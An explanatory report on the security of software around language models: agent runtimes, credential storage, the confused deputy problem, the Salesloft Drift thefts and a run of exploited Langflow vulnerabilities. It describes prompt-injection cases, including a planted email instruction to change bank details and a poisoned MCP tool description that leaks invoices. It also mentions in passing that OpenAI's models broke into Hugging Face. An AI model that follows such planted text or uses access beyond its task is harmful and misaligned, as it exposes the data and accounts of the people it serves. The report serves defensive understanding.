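# The security of software built around language models: agent runtimes, workflow builders and the credentials they hold

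## The software around a language model

A language model takes in text and produces text. When an "AI agent" reads a mailbox, runs a script or changes a database record, ordinary software around the model performs the action. That software is the application layer, which includes everything between the model and the systems it affects, but not the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Its central component is usually an agent runtime, a program that calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Coding assistants are agent runtimes for programmers. A workflow builder, such as Langflow, Flowise or n8n, is a server on which users combine model calls, code and connections to other services into automated processes. A model gateway, such as LiteLLM, forwards requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. A tool server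 offers actions, such as a database query, for an agent to call.

These programs store credentials, which are secrets that prove a right of access, such as passwords and API keys. A system's credentials and its access to a shell, files and networks make up its action authority, or what it is able to do. An attacker who takes over the software gets that authority even if the model itself has no weakness. In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) trace many security failures in agents to this surrounding software, such as credentials left in configuration files or tools that pass untrusted input to dangerous operations. Their scanner for such flaws found 40 of the 42 in a set of 22 code samples, while Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10. Zhang and colleagues assembled the samples themselves, which probably favors their tool, but part of the gap arose because ten of the flaws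 were in agent configuration files, which Semgrep's rules did not cover.

### One request, step by step

At a hypothetical company, the finance team uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent can read a mailbox and a shared drive, and can write to the accounting database. It holds a token for the company's chat service, where staff give it instructions, and a key for the model provider, which bills the company for each call. The runtime and all its credentials are on one rented server. An employee types into the chat: "Enter the March invoice from Halden Paper."

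1. The chat service delivers the message to the runtime. The employee has decided what she wants, and the runtime decides whether to take instructions from her. She may have no access to the accounting database herself. The agent does.

2. The runtime assembles the model's input: the developer's standing instructions, her message, and a list of tools with a name, a description and an argument format for each. It sends all this to the provider with the model-provider key. OpenAI's servers insert the tool definitions into the system message, as OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, so a tool's description reaches the model alongside the developer's instructions.

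3. The model selects a tool and fills in the arguments, here a mailbox search for "Halden Paper" and "March". This is the most consequential decision on the path, and the component that makes it cannot carry it out. "The model never runs anything on its own," in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Its output is a structured block of text that names a tool.

4. The runtime receives the block and can run the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to approve. In the basic loop that Anthropic documents, it runs each requested tool and continues until the model stops requesting them. Any check at this point is something the developer has to add.

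5. The runtime looks up the mailbox token. The model has no part in this step, and the token need never appear in its input.

6. The mail server checks the token and returns the email with the invoice. It decides only whether the token is valid for that mailbox. It has no information about who prompted the search or why.

7. The runtime adds the email to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. From now on the model's input contains text that an outsider wrote.

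The loop then repeats. The model requests a new entry in the accounting database, the runtime fetches the database password, and the database adds the entry. When the model returns a sentence with no tool request, the runtime posts it to the chat and stops.

Some tools run outside the customer's application. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and certain code on its own servers, in its own loop, and the application usually receives the results after they have run. Software still executes them, but the customer loses step 4, where its own runtime could have refused.

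### Trust boundaries

The path crosses several trust boundaries, which are lines between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, or two processes on one machine. Calls that cross a trust boundary often need authentication, which verifies who is calling, and authorization, which checks whether the caller is allowed to make the request. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* adds that data crossing the boundary may need to be validated or blocked.

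A boundary drawn on a diagram gives no protection unless something enforces it. Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modeling, has shortened "trust boundary" to "boundary" in its new edition because some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust". In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he notes that people use "boundary" for the location, the policy that should hold there and the technical system that enforces the policy. An agent can easily have the location and the policy but lack the enforcement. In 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Shostack blames the break-in partly on OpenAI's failure to consider how to make its boundaries work.

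The model and the runtime need a boundary between them because the model's output depends on everything in its input, and outsiders write some of that input. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the text is in a web page, email or document that the agent retrieves. Filters help but do not stop it reliably. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output must be validated before it is executed, and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The survey also places the model's weights in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the whole system. This is consistent with treating the output as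 untrusted, because even a model with untampered weights can turn a hostile email into a hostile request.

Anthropic had to address this boundary while building Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. The first design put the runtime, the session log, the credentials and the code written by the model, Claude, in a single container, an isolated environment for running programs. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the access tokens, which an attacker could then use to start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers separated these parts and moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault. A proxy now fetches the right token and makes the call, so neither the generated code nor the runtime handles it. This protects the tokens from theft, but the proxy can still make a harmful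 call if planted text leads the model to request one that the token permits.

A runtime should trust neither the arguments it sends to a tool nor the results it gets back. The model writes the arguments, possibly under an outsider's influence. Zhang and colleagues include in their samples a pattern from production code, a calculator tool that passes its argument to Python's eval function. Eval executes whatever expression it gets, so a tool meant for sums can also run programs. Such bugs are not rare. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 frameworks, with real exploits, through which an attacker could run code. The tool's results then go into the model's input, and they can also carry an outsider's text. The invoice agent's mail tool, for example, may work exactly as its developer intended and still deliver text from anyone who has the email address.

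The server has a boundary around it for an older reason. Like any other machine, it has an operating system, a login page and installed libraries, and it holds every credential the invoice agent uses. The most serious flaw here is remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Those commands typically run with the permissions of the program the attacker broke into. An intruder's reach is everything they could read or change after taking over one component. If that component is the runtime, their reach extends to the mailbox, the drive, the accounts, the chat and the model account.

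### The confused deputy

A system can do the wrong thing even when every check at these boundaries works. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by Norm Hardy, describes the classic case, which he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The company had also altered the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so it had given the compiler permission to write files in that directory. The billing records were stored there too. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

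Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to give them. It cannot refuse every file name in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in the directory unprotected. The code was correct until the company added the license.

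According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the license, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and the compiler has its own for the statistics file. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

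In the invoice agent, the runtime is the deputy. A supplier has no access to the accounting database but can send an email. Suppose the email contains, below a genuine invoice, an instruction to replace the bank account on file for a different supplier. If the model turns that instruction into a database request, the runtime supplies the password and the database accepts the valid login. The agent is in a worse position than Tymshare's compiler, which received the user's file name as a separate item. The model receives the employee's request and the supplier's instruction in one input, and the resulting tool call doesn't reliably show which one prompted it. To apply Hardy's remedy here, somebody has to decide what the task may read or change before the model reads the email.

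### How flaws are recorded

Vulnerabilities in agent software are listed in the same public catalogs as those in any other software. A CVE is the public identifier of a known vulnerability. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that each vulnerability has one record, so that everyone who cites it is discussing the same issue. CVSS is the usual scale for severity. It runs from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above rated critical. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that CVSS is "not a measure of risk".

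A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is one with evidence of real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the official list, and the firm VulnCheck keeps a separate one. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts failed attempts and attacks on decoy machines as exploitation, but not scanning or researchers' demonstrations. An entry in CISA's list therefore does not prove that anyone lost data.

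### Two routes to the same credentials

Suppose the invoice agent's server has an administration page open to the internet, with a remote code execution flaw that the company has not patched. An attacker finds the page in a scan and sends it a crafted request that lets them run commands. They copy the configuration file, which holds the database password, the mailbox and chat tokens and the model-provider key. The model may have been idle throughout, and training it to resist prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. Attackers do target this kind of software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 covers known exploitation of AI gateways, agents and workflow automation.

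An attacker can also write text for the model to read instead of attacking the server. Microsoft describes such an attack on a finance team's agent much like the invented one. It names no victim and presents the case as a pattern built on techniques that the firm Invariant Labs disclosed in April 2025. The agent checks suppliers' bank details with an outside service, which it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets agents find and call tool servers. The team approves the service for production without a separate security review. Later, a developer pushes an update that changes the tool's description, which the model uses to work out when and how to call the tool. The new description includes, among what look like formatting notes, an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the call.

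An analyst then asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. The agent retrieves the invoices under the analyst's permissions and sends the summary to the outside server along with the bank-details check. The server passes the summary to the attacker and returns a plausible answer. The attacker never sees a password, and Microsoft warns that default configurations may not raise an alert.

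## The credentials and permissions agent systems hold

Agents that write code, browse the web or run in a company's cloud account hold kinds of credentials beyond the invoice agent's five. The table gives the usual lifetimes and permissions for the main classes, though services differ and administrators can often set shorter lifetimes or narrower permissions.

| Credential | Who issues it | How long it usually lasts | What it typically allows |
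|---|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key | The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Until someone revokes it | Model calls billed to the owner, sometimes access to uploaded files |
| Cloud role | The cloud provider, as temporary credentials for a machine or program | Minutes to hours, with automatic renewal | Whatever the role's policy permits, such as reading storage or starting servers |
| Database connection string | The database's administrator | Until someone changes the password | Reading, and often changing, the tables open to that account |
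| OAuth token for mail or business software | The service, after a user or administrator consents | About an hour for an access token, weeks or longer for a refresh token | The actions consented to, such as reading mail |
| Repository token | The code host, such as GitHub | Until its expiry date, if it has one | Reading private code, often changing it |
| SSH key | The user generates it and an administrator installs its public half on a server | No built-in expiry | Logging in to the server and running commands |
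| Browser session | The website, after a login | Hours to months | Most of what the logged-in user can do, without a password |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act for them in another service without giving it their password. The program gets a short-lived access token and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens while the authorization remains valid. Someone who steals only the access token may be able to use it for an hour, but someone who also steals the refresh token, and any secret the program needs to use it, can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the authorization.

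Cloud roles have a similar weakness. A program on a cloud server typically requests temporary credentials from an address that only that server can reach. Copied credentials soon expire, but an intruder who is still on the server can request more.

Most of the other classes of credential work until somebody revokes or replaces them, which often doesn't happen. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked. They came from all kinds of software, so the rate for agents may differ, but agents use many of the same types of static key.

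### Where the software keeps them

An agent that works unattended must use its credentials without a person typing them in. An intruder who runs commands through the runtime can look them up the same way the agent does. Where the credentials are stored mainly affects how much work this takes.

The simplest place to keep a credential is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Any code inside the program can read it. Any program it launches, including a shell that an agent opens to run the model's commands, inherits a copy by default. According to SecurityWeek, VulnCheck saw attackers exploit a flaw in Langflow and query environment variables, secret keys and SSH access.

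Configuration files store the same values as text on disk. The runtime must be able to read the file, so an intruder acting as the runtime can read it too. Developers also copy these files between machines and sometimes publish them by mistake. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for MCP. Among those that still worked, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. Keys for web-search and scraping services were also common. A stolen search key mostly costs its owner money, but a stolen connection string can expose a company's records. Documentation for MCP servers adds to the problem because it often recommends putting credentials directly in these files, as GitGuardian notes.

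Workflow builders, which store connections for many users, typically keep credentials in an encrypted database. The server needs the key to decrypt credentials when workflows use them, so the key is often stored in a file or an environment variable on the same host. The encryption protects a database backup stolen without the key, but it does little against an intruder on the server, who can read both the database and the key or run the builder's decryption code.

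Some operators keep secrets off the disk and have the program fetch them from a secrets manager. The program still needs the plain values in its memory to use them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers on decoy servers who extracted the master key of LiteLLM, the model gateway, from the running process because no file contained it.

Credentials can also end up in the model's context, the text that the runtime sends with each call. A user may paste in a password, or a tool may print one. The runtime then sends it to the model provider with every later call that includes that part of the conversation, and may save it in a transcript. The model can repeat the credential in an answer or put it in the arguments of a tool call. An attacker may be able to get it just by planting text that makes the model reveal it, without taking over the process.

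A separate proxy, like the one in Anthropic's Managed Agents, keeps tokens out of the runtime altogether.

### Credential leaks in agent skills

A skill is a package of instructions and code that a user adds to an agent. Many runtimes execute that code directly on the user's machine with the runtime's own permissions. The code can read environment variables and configuration files without anyone approving its access to each credential, an arrangement that security researchers call ambient authority.

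*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills expose the credentials they can read. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace on February 12, 2026, and used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after planting fake credentials that they could trace back to the skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the content it processed, while the researchers recorded network traffic, file writes and printed output. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and cleared 907, mostly because the skill needed the credential and had declared its use.

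The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 issues between them. The reviewers judged 83 of the skills malicious and 437 merely careless. The careless skills accounted for 1,371 issues:

- 1,007 exposed credentials in logs, debugging output or responses.
- 249 had credentials written into the skill's code, documentation or configuration.
- 110 passed credentials insecurely, for example as command-line arguments that other programs on the machine can read.
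- 5 left credentials behind in places such as temporary files and shell histories.

Exposed output therefore makes up 73.5% of the careless issues, the figure the paper emphasizes, and 59% of all issues. It is so common because programmers often print values to check that their code works, and an agent runtime adds whatever a skill prints to the model's context so that the model can learn the result of the command. In an ordinary script, the output would appear only on the programmer's own screen. Credentials leaked this way in 394 of the 520 skills. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token after login, so anyone who could get text into the model's context could then ask for them.

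These figures count exposures, whether or not a theft followed. When a skill prints a user's own token into that user's session, an attacker still needs a way to extract it, such as an email with planted instructions. Chen and colleagues also state that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their test results. They classed 237 of the 520 as vulnerable because those skills leaked under attack, and those 237 had leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs. But the study probably missed some leaks, because its code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow secrets copied from one variable to another.

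Credentials written into a skill usually belong to its developer, and everyone who downloads the skill gets them. Chen and colleagues found such credentials in more than 50 independent copies of projects after developers had removed them from the originals, so the owner also has to revoke the key. About 72% of these cases came from projects whose change history mentioned an AI coding tool. The study gives no such share for skills without leaks, so this figure alone does not show that AI tools make the problem worse. GitGuardian, however, found that code changes made with Claude Code leaked secrets about 3.2% of the time, twice its baseline rate. It adds that some of these leaks may reflect inexperienced developers who ignored the tool's warnings.

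### How permissions accumulate

An agent often has more access than any one task requires because it serves many tasks. The invoice agent needs the shared drive only when a request involves a supplier's contract stored there, but it has the drive token all the time. Its builder could not know in advance which requests would need a contract, and nobody may be present to approve access when one arrives. The practical choice is to give the agent, before it starts, all the access it might need.

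Products can make it easier to give an agent broad permissions than narrow ones. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where employees build agents with little or no code, agents access other services through connectors. If the builder adds a whole connector, the agent may use every operation it offers, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. Adding only selected actions limits the agent to those. For connectors that do not define separate permissions, the agent gets a generic one.

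Agents also tend to keep old access. Microsoft (2026) lists ten common misconfigurations it has seen in practice, including unused connections, keys pasted into an agent during testing, and agents whose owners have left the organization. A published agent that nobody uses can still respond to a call, with whatever access it was left with.

Sharing an agent adds another problem, since the agent has to act under somebody's account. In Copilot Studio, a tool can use the account of whoever is chatting with the agent, which limits it to what that person could already do. It can also use the account of the agent's maker, the person who built it, and then everyone who can chat with the agent gets some of the maker's access. This makes the agent a confused deputy even without planted text, because an employee may ask an ordinary question and receive records that their own account could not open.

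Makers can have sensible reasons for letting an agent use their own credentials. Duffy (2026), posting on Microsoft's help forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a business service platform, through his agent. He thought his own read-only access was enough for this, so he switched the tool to "maker-provided credentials". Microsoft recommends the maker's account for low-risk uses, such as a weather forecast, and the user's account wherever access should depend on who is asking.

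Sources disagree about whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. Microsoft's list of misconfigurations describes user credentials as the default, with a warning when a maker changes the setting, but also calls the maker's account the default for "certain tools". In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security firm BeyondTrust, states that Copilot Studio defaults to the maker's credentials. Duffy had to select the maker's credentials, so they evidently weren't the default for his tool. The default probably varies by tool, and an administrator would have to check each one. Microsoft's documentation is clear that makers can choose either option unless an administrator blocks one.

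Microsoft set August 25, 2026 as the general release date for the control that blocks maker credentials, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio. The control is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, every tool in the affected environment immediately requires the user to sign in. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because no user is there to sign in.

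In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an event trigger, which starts an agent when something happens, such as a file arriving, can authenticate only with the credentials of the agent's maker. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* adds that an agent can run autonomously only if every action that requires authentication also uses the maker's credentials. Copilot Studio warns the maker before publishing because users may gain access through the agent to data they aren't authorized to see, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*.

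### Calculating reach

An intruder's reach can be estimated from the credentials on the component they take over. If A(c) is the set of things that credential c allows, reach is the union of A(c) over every credential stored there. A union counts each item once, even if several credentials open it. For the invoice agent, suppose the following numbers, all invented:

| Credential | Can read | Can change or use | Needed for the Halden Paper invoice |
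|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | 40,000 emails | Nothing | Read 1 email |
| Drive token | 12,000 files | Nothing | Nothing |
| Database password | 150,000 records | The same 150,000 records | Read 1 supplier record, add 1 entry |
| Chat token | 20,000 messages and 3,000 attached files | Post in 40 channels | Read 1 message, post 1 reply |
| Model-provider key | Nothing | Up to $2,000 of model calls a month | A few calls |

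The "can read" column adds up to 225,000 items, or 223,000 distinct items if the drive token also opens 2,000 of the files attached to chat messages. The intruder can also alter any of the 150,000 accounting records, post as the agent in 40 channels and spend the company's model budget.

To enter the Halden Paper invoice, the agent needs to read three of those 223,000 items. It has other invoices to process too, but with 4,000 similar invoices a year it would read at most 12,000 items, or about 5% of the items its credentials let it access.

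Limiting an agent's tools restricts what a manipulated model can request, but not what an intruder can do with the agent's credentials. If the database tool can only add entries, for example, an intruder with the database password can still connect directly and edit or delete records, unless the database account's permissions prevent it.

Using the maker's credentials can change the result even if the agent's job stays the same. Suppose the finance manager built the agent and connected the drive with her own account, which has access to 90,000 files, including payroll and all 3,000 chat attachments. The union grows to 300,000 items. The intruder can also edit any drive files she can edit, unless the token is read-only.

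Even this total can be too low, because the data may contain credentials. If one of the 40,000 emails includes a working password for the company's bank portal, the agent can also access the portal, even though that password would not appear in a list of the agent's credentials.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used the credentials of an AI chat agent to steal data from hundreds of organizations. Companies put the agent, Drift, on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift's owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected the agent to those companies' other systems, mainly Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records and support requests.

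According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the incident-response firm Mandiant found that the attackers had access to a Salesloft GitHub account months earlier, from March to June, and downloaded content from its code repositories. They later got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and stole the customers' tokens there. None of the reported steps involved manipulating the chat agent's model.

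Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the main thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data and searched it for secrets, including AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. They presented valid tokens, so they did not need a vulnerability in Salesforce itself. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. On August 28, the investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

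*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, published by CyberScoop, reports Larsen's statement that Google's analysts knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The Record later cited him as saying there were at least 700 victims. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that only 22 companies had publicly confirmed they were affected. The larger figure better indicates how many organizations the stolen tokens exposed, but it does not establish what the attackers took from each.

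The number is so high because Salesloft held tokens for all these organizations. Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organization connected to Drift. The attackers could therefore do anything that any customer had allowed Drift to do, and no customer could have worked out the full extent of that access from its own settings.

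Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims and reconstructed the attack from its logs (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on August 12 with a stolen credential and spent several days studying how the company organized its support cases. On August 17 they exported the text of those cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare six days later, on August 23.

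Some customers had put secrets in their support requests, although Cloudflare does not ask for them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 API tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no sign of suspicious use. The chat agent's access to support cases had exposed credentials that nobody had given it, but Cloudflare's other systems were not compromised.

A similar chain led to a breach in 2026 at Vercel, which hosts web applications. Trend Micro traces it to malware at an outside company, Context.ai, in about February. Attackers used Context.ai's Google Workspace OAuth tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems. There they reached the environment variables of a reportedly limited number of customers' projects. Developers commonly keep the keys to other services in these variables.

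## Workflow builders and agent frameworks that execute code

Workflow builders run code for their users as part of normal operation. In Langflow, Flowise or n8n, a workflow is a graph in which each node performs one step, such as fetching an email, calling a model or updating a database, and passes its output to the next. Ready-made nodes do not cover every need, so users can also write their own code, which the server executes when it builds or runs the workflow. In Langflow, users write this code in Python as custom components, which IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* describes as a supported feature.

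In a workflow builder that executes code, anyone who can submit or edit a workflow can run programs on the server, unless the product isolates that code. They could add a node that reads the server's environment variables and sends them to an outside address, without exploiting any bug. This hardly matters on a laptop with one user, who could run the same program directly. On a shared server that holds a company's keys, security depends on who can get the server to accept a workflow and on what the workflow's code can access.

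### Langflow's code-checking endpoint

Langflow is an open-source builder owned by IBM. Its editor checks custom code for errors by sending it to an endpoint, an address on the server that accepts requests from programs. To find faulty imports, the server compiled the code and then executed its function definitions. IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* (2026) explains that this is risky because Python evaluates the default value of a function's argument when it defines the function. An attacker could write a command as a default value, and the server would run it during the check without anyone calling the function.

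In Langflow versions before 1.3.0, the endpoint did not require a login. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), named after the flaw's identifier, lists its severity as 9.8. Langflow's developers trusted any caller who could reach the endpoint and treated defining a function as harmless. The fix added a login requirement, which corrected the first mistake, but the server still executed the function definitions it received.

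### Workflows supplied by strangers

A Langflow user can make a workflow public so that people without accounts can use it, for example as a chatbot. A separate endpoint builds these public workflows. According to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, this endpoint let callers supply their own workflow data in an optional field. If they did, the server built their workflow instead of the stored one and executed the Python code in its nodes while assembling the graph, before the workflow itself started. The vulnerability is CVE-2026-33017, rated 9.3.

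The attacker needed the identifier of one public workflow, which appears in shared links. If the server had automatic login on, as it was by default, the attacker could create their own public workflow.

Requiring a login could not fix this flaw, because the endpoint exists for people who have no login. The advisory instead recommended removing the optional field, so that a stranger could run only the workflow its owner had published. When it came out on March 17, 2026, the advisory listed 1.8.1 as the last affected version. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) later extended the range to everything before 1.9.0, so an operator who had relied on the advisory and moved to 1.8.2 would still have been vulnerable.

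Sysdig, which sells cloud-security software, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the advisory. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attack to March 18, about 20 hours after the advisory was published. Four internet addresses, probably used by one operator, sent the same test command. Others then listed directories and tried to download a second program. Almost 25 hours after the advisory, one attacker copied the server's environment variables, searched for databases and configuration files, and read the secrets in them.

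Sysdig recorded six addresses in 48 hours. Two of them sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two or three attackers. Sysdig says that no public exploit code existed when the attacks began and that the attackers worked from the advisory's description. But the advisory includes a complete working request, and OSV dates the advisory's last modification to eleven minutes after publication, so the attackers probably had less to work out than Sysdig suggests. The 20 hours are still a useful warning for operators, since Sysdig puts the median time to deploy a patch at about 20 days.

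### CVE-2026-0768 and the secrets attackers wanted

Researchers at the security firm Trend Micro had meanwhile found another way to run code through the code-checking endpoint without a login. The attacker's code ran as root, the account with full control of the operating system. The researchers reported the flaw through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors. The initiative sent the report to Langflow in July 2025, asked about a fix twice that autumn, and published the flaw in January 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) names no fixed version, and the only useful protection it lists is restricting access to the product.

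The flaw affects versions up to 1.4.2, even though version 1.3.0 added a login requirement to the endpoint. The most likely explanation is Langflow's automatic login setting. According to Langflow's documentation, servers running versions before 1.5 with this setting on accepted API requests without a key and treated visitors as superusers, who have full control of Langflow. The login requirement would therefore have done little to protect those servers. Version 1.5 began requiring a key for most endpoints, which would explain why the affected range stops just before it.

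VulnCheck first saw attackers use CVE-2026-0768 around the end of August 2026, on decoy servers in the UK. SecurityWeek reported more than 360 attempts by that Monday. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* that the attackers looked for Langflow, OpenAI and AWS keys, the secret key that protects Langflow's stored credentials, SSH access, and shell history, which can contain passwords that an administrator typed as part of a command.

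VulnCheck also watched two longer intrusions on decoys, described in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity. One attacker got in on May 20, 2026, through a flaw in file uploads, installed remote-control software and ten days later ran a program that took 20 seconds to collect credentials and send them out. The other attacker got in through CVE-2025-3248, a year after its fix, and mined cryptocurrency, which requires the server's processing power but not its keys. This attacker also switched off the system's audit log and then used the server to scan for more targets.

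### Automatic login

When automatic login is on, the Langflow editor signs in every visitor as a superuser without a password, according to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*. Version 1.5 introduced a requirement for keys, but another endpoint still gave a superuser token to any caller who asked for one. IBM's bulletin on that endpoint, CVE-2026-9103, adds that the token remained valid for 365 days.

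An attacker could use this token to run code through the code-checking endpoint. This vulnerability, CVE-2026-9198, is rated 9.8 and affected default installations from version 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes how the attacker first requested the token from the server, which satisfied the login requirement from 2025, and then submitted code to the checker as a superuser.

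IBM fixed the flaw in version 1.10.1. According to its bulletin on CVE-2026-7873, a related flaw in the same endpoint, the server now compiles the submitted code without executing it. This change corrected the second mistake behind CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after the first was fixed. By August 6, 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore was warning in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-9198.

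In Langflow 1.10.1 and earlier, an operator could follow the security advice to turn off automatic login and still leave a working superuser account with a publicly known password. Langflow had created the account and was supposed to remove it when an operator disabled the setting. According to *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, on the security firm Horizon3.ai's site, the removal failed if the account had a recorded login, which automatic login created in normal use.

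Langflow 1.13.0, released on October 22, 2026, turned off automatic login in the official Python packages, source archives and Docker images. According to the release notes, operators should set a superuser password and then sign in with it.

### The October 2026 flaws

The same version fixed two more critical flaws, both rated 9.8 and exploitable without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. They affect every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0, so an operator who chose the newest release in the older series remained vulnerable. IBM offers no workaround.

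IBM's brief public descriptions leave some doubt about what went wrong in each case. In the bulletin, IBM attributes one flaw to the listing of tools through MCP, which Langflow can use to offer its workflows to other agents, and another to an incomplete fix to an automatic-login control. Langflow's documentation for version 1.5 had stated that the MCP endpoints never required authentication, even though the developers had already begun requiring it for most other endpoints.

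A public module for Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, uses CVE-2026-93680 to connect to a server without credentials and list its tools, but it does not run code. The module's author tested it with automatic login on. IBM has not stated whether servers with automatic login off are also vulnerable, so operators who cannot upgrade should not rely on turning it off for protection.

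IBM's bulletin also covers CVE-2026-110193, in Langflow's Agentic Assistant. A user with a low-privileged account could get the assistant to generate or submit component code that ran operating system commands on the server.

CISA's catalog listed six exploited Langflow flaws as of October 30, 2026. Three are described above. The other three, shown in a table by Reiter and colleagues, are CVE-2025-34291, CVE-2026-0770 and CVE-2026-55255.

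| Langflow flaw | Affected versions | Added to CISA's catalog |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Before 1.3.0 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Before 1.9.0 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Up to 1.4.2 | Not listed by October 30 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | August 4, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | Not listed by October 30 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | Not listed by October 30 |

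An operator who waits for CISA to list a Langflow vulnerability before patching it may be exposed to attacks already under way. CISA added CVE-2026-33017 to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities a week after Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit it. CVE-2026-0768 was still missing from the catalog two months after VulnCheck reported attacks on it.

### n8n, Flowise and Kestra

Other builders have had similar flaws, some of which require the attacker to have an account. In n8n, users can put expressions, which are short pieces of JavaScript, into the fields of a node. An expression might take a customer's name from the previous step and insert it into an email. n8n is meant to evaluate expressions in a restricted environment, but CVE-2025-68613, an expression injection flaw, allowed a crafted expression to escape it and run code with the permissions of the n8n process. The flaw is rated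 9.9 even though the attacker needed an account that could edit workflows, because exploiting it could give them control of a server that held other people's credentials. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0.

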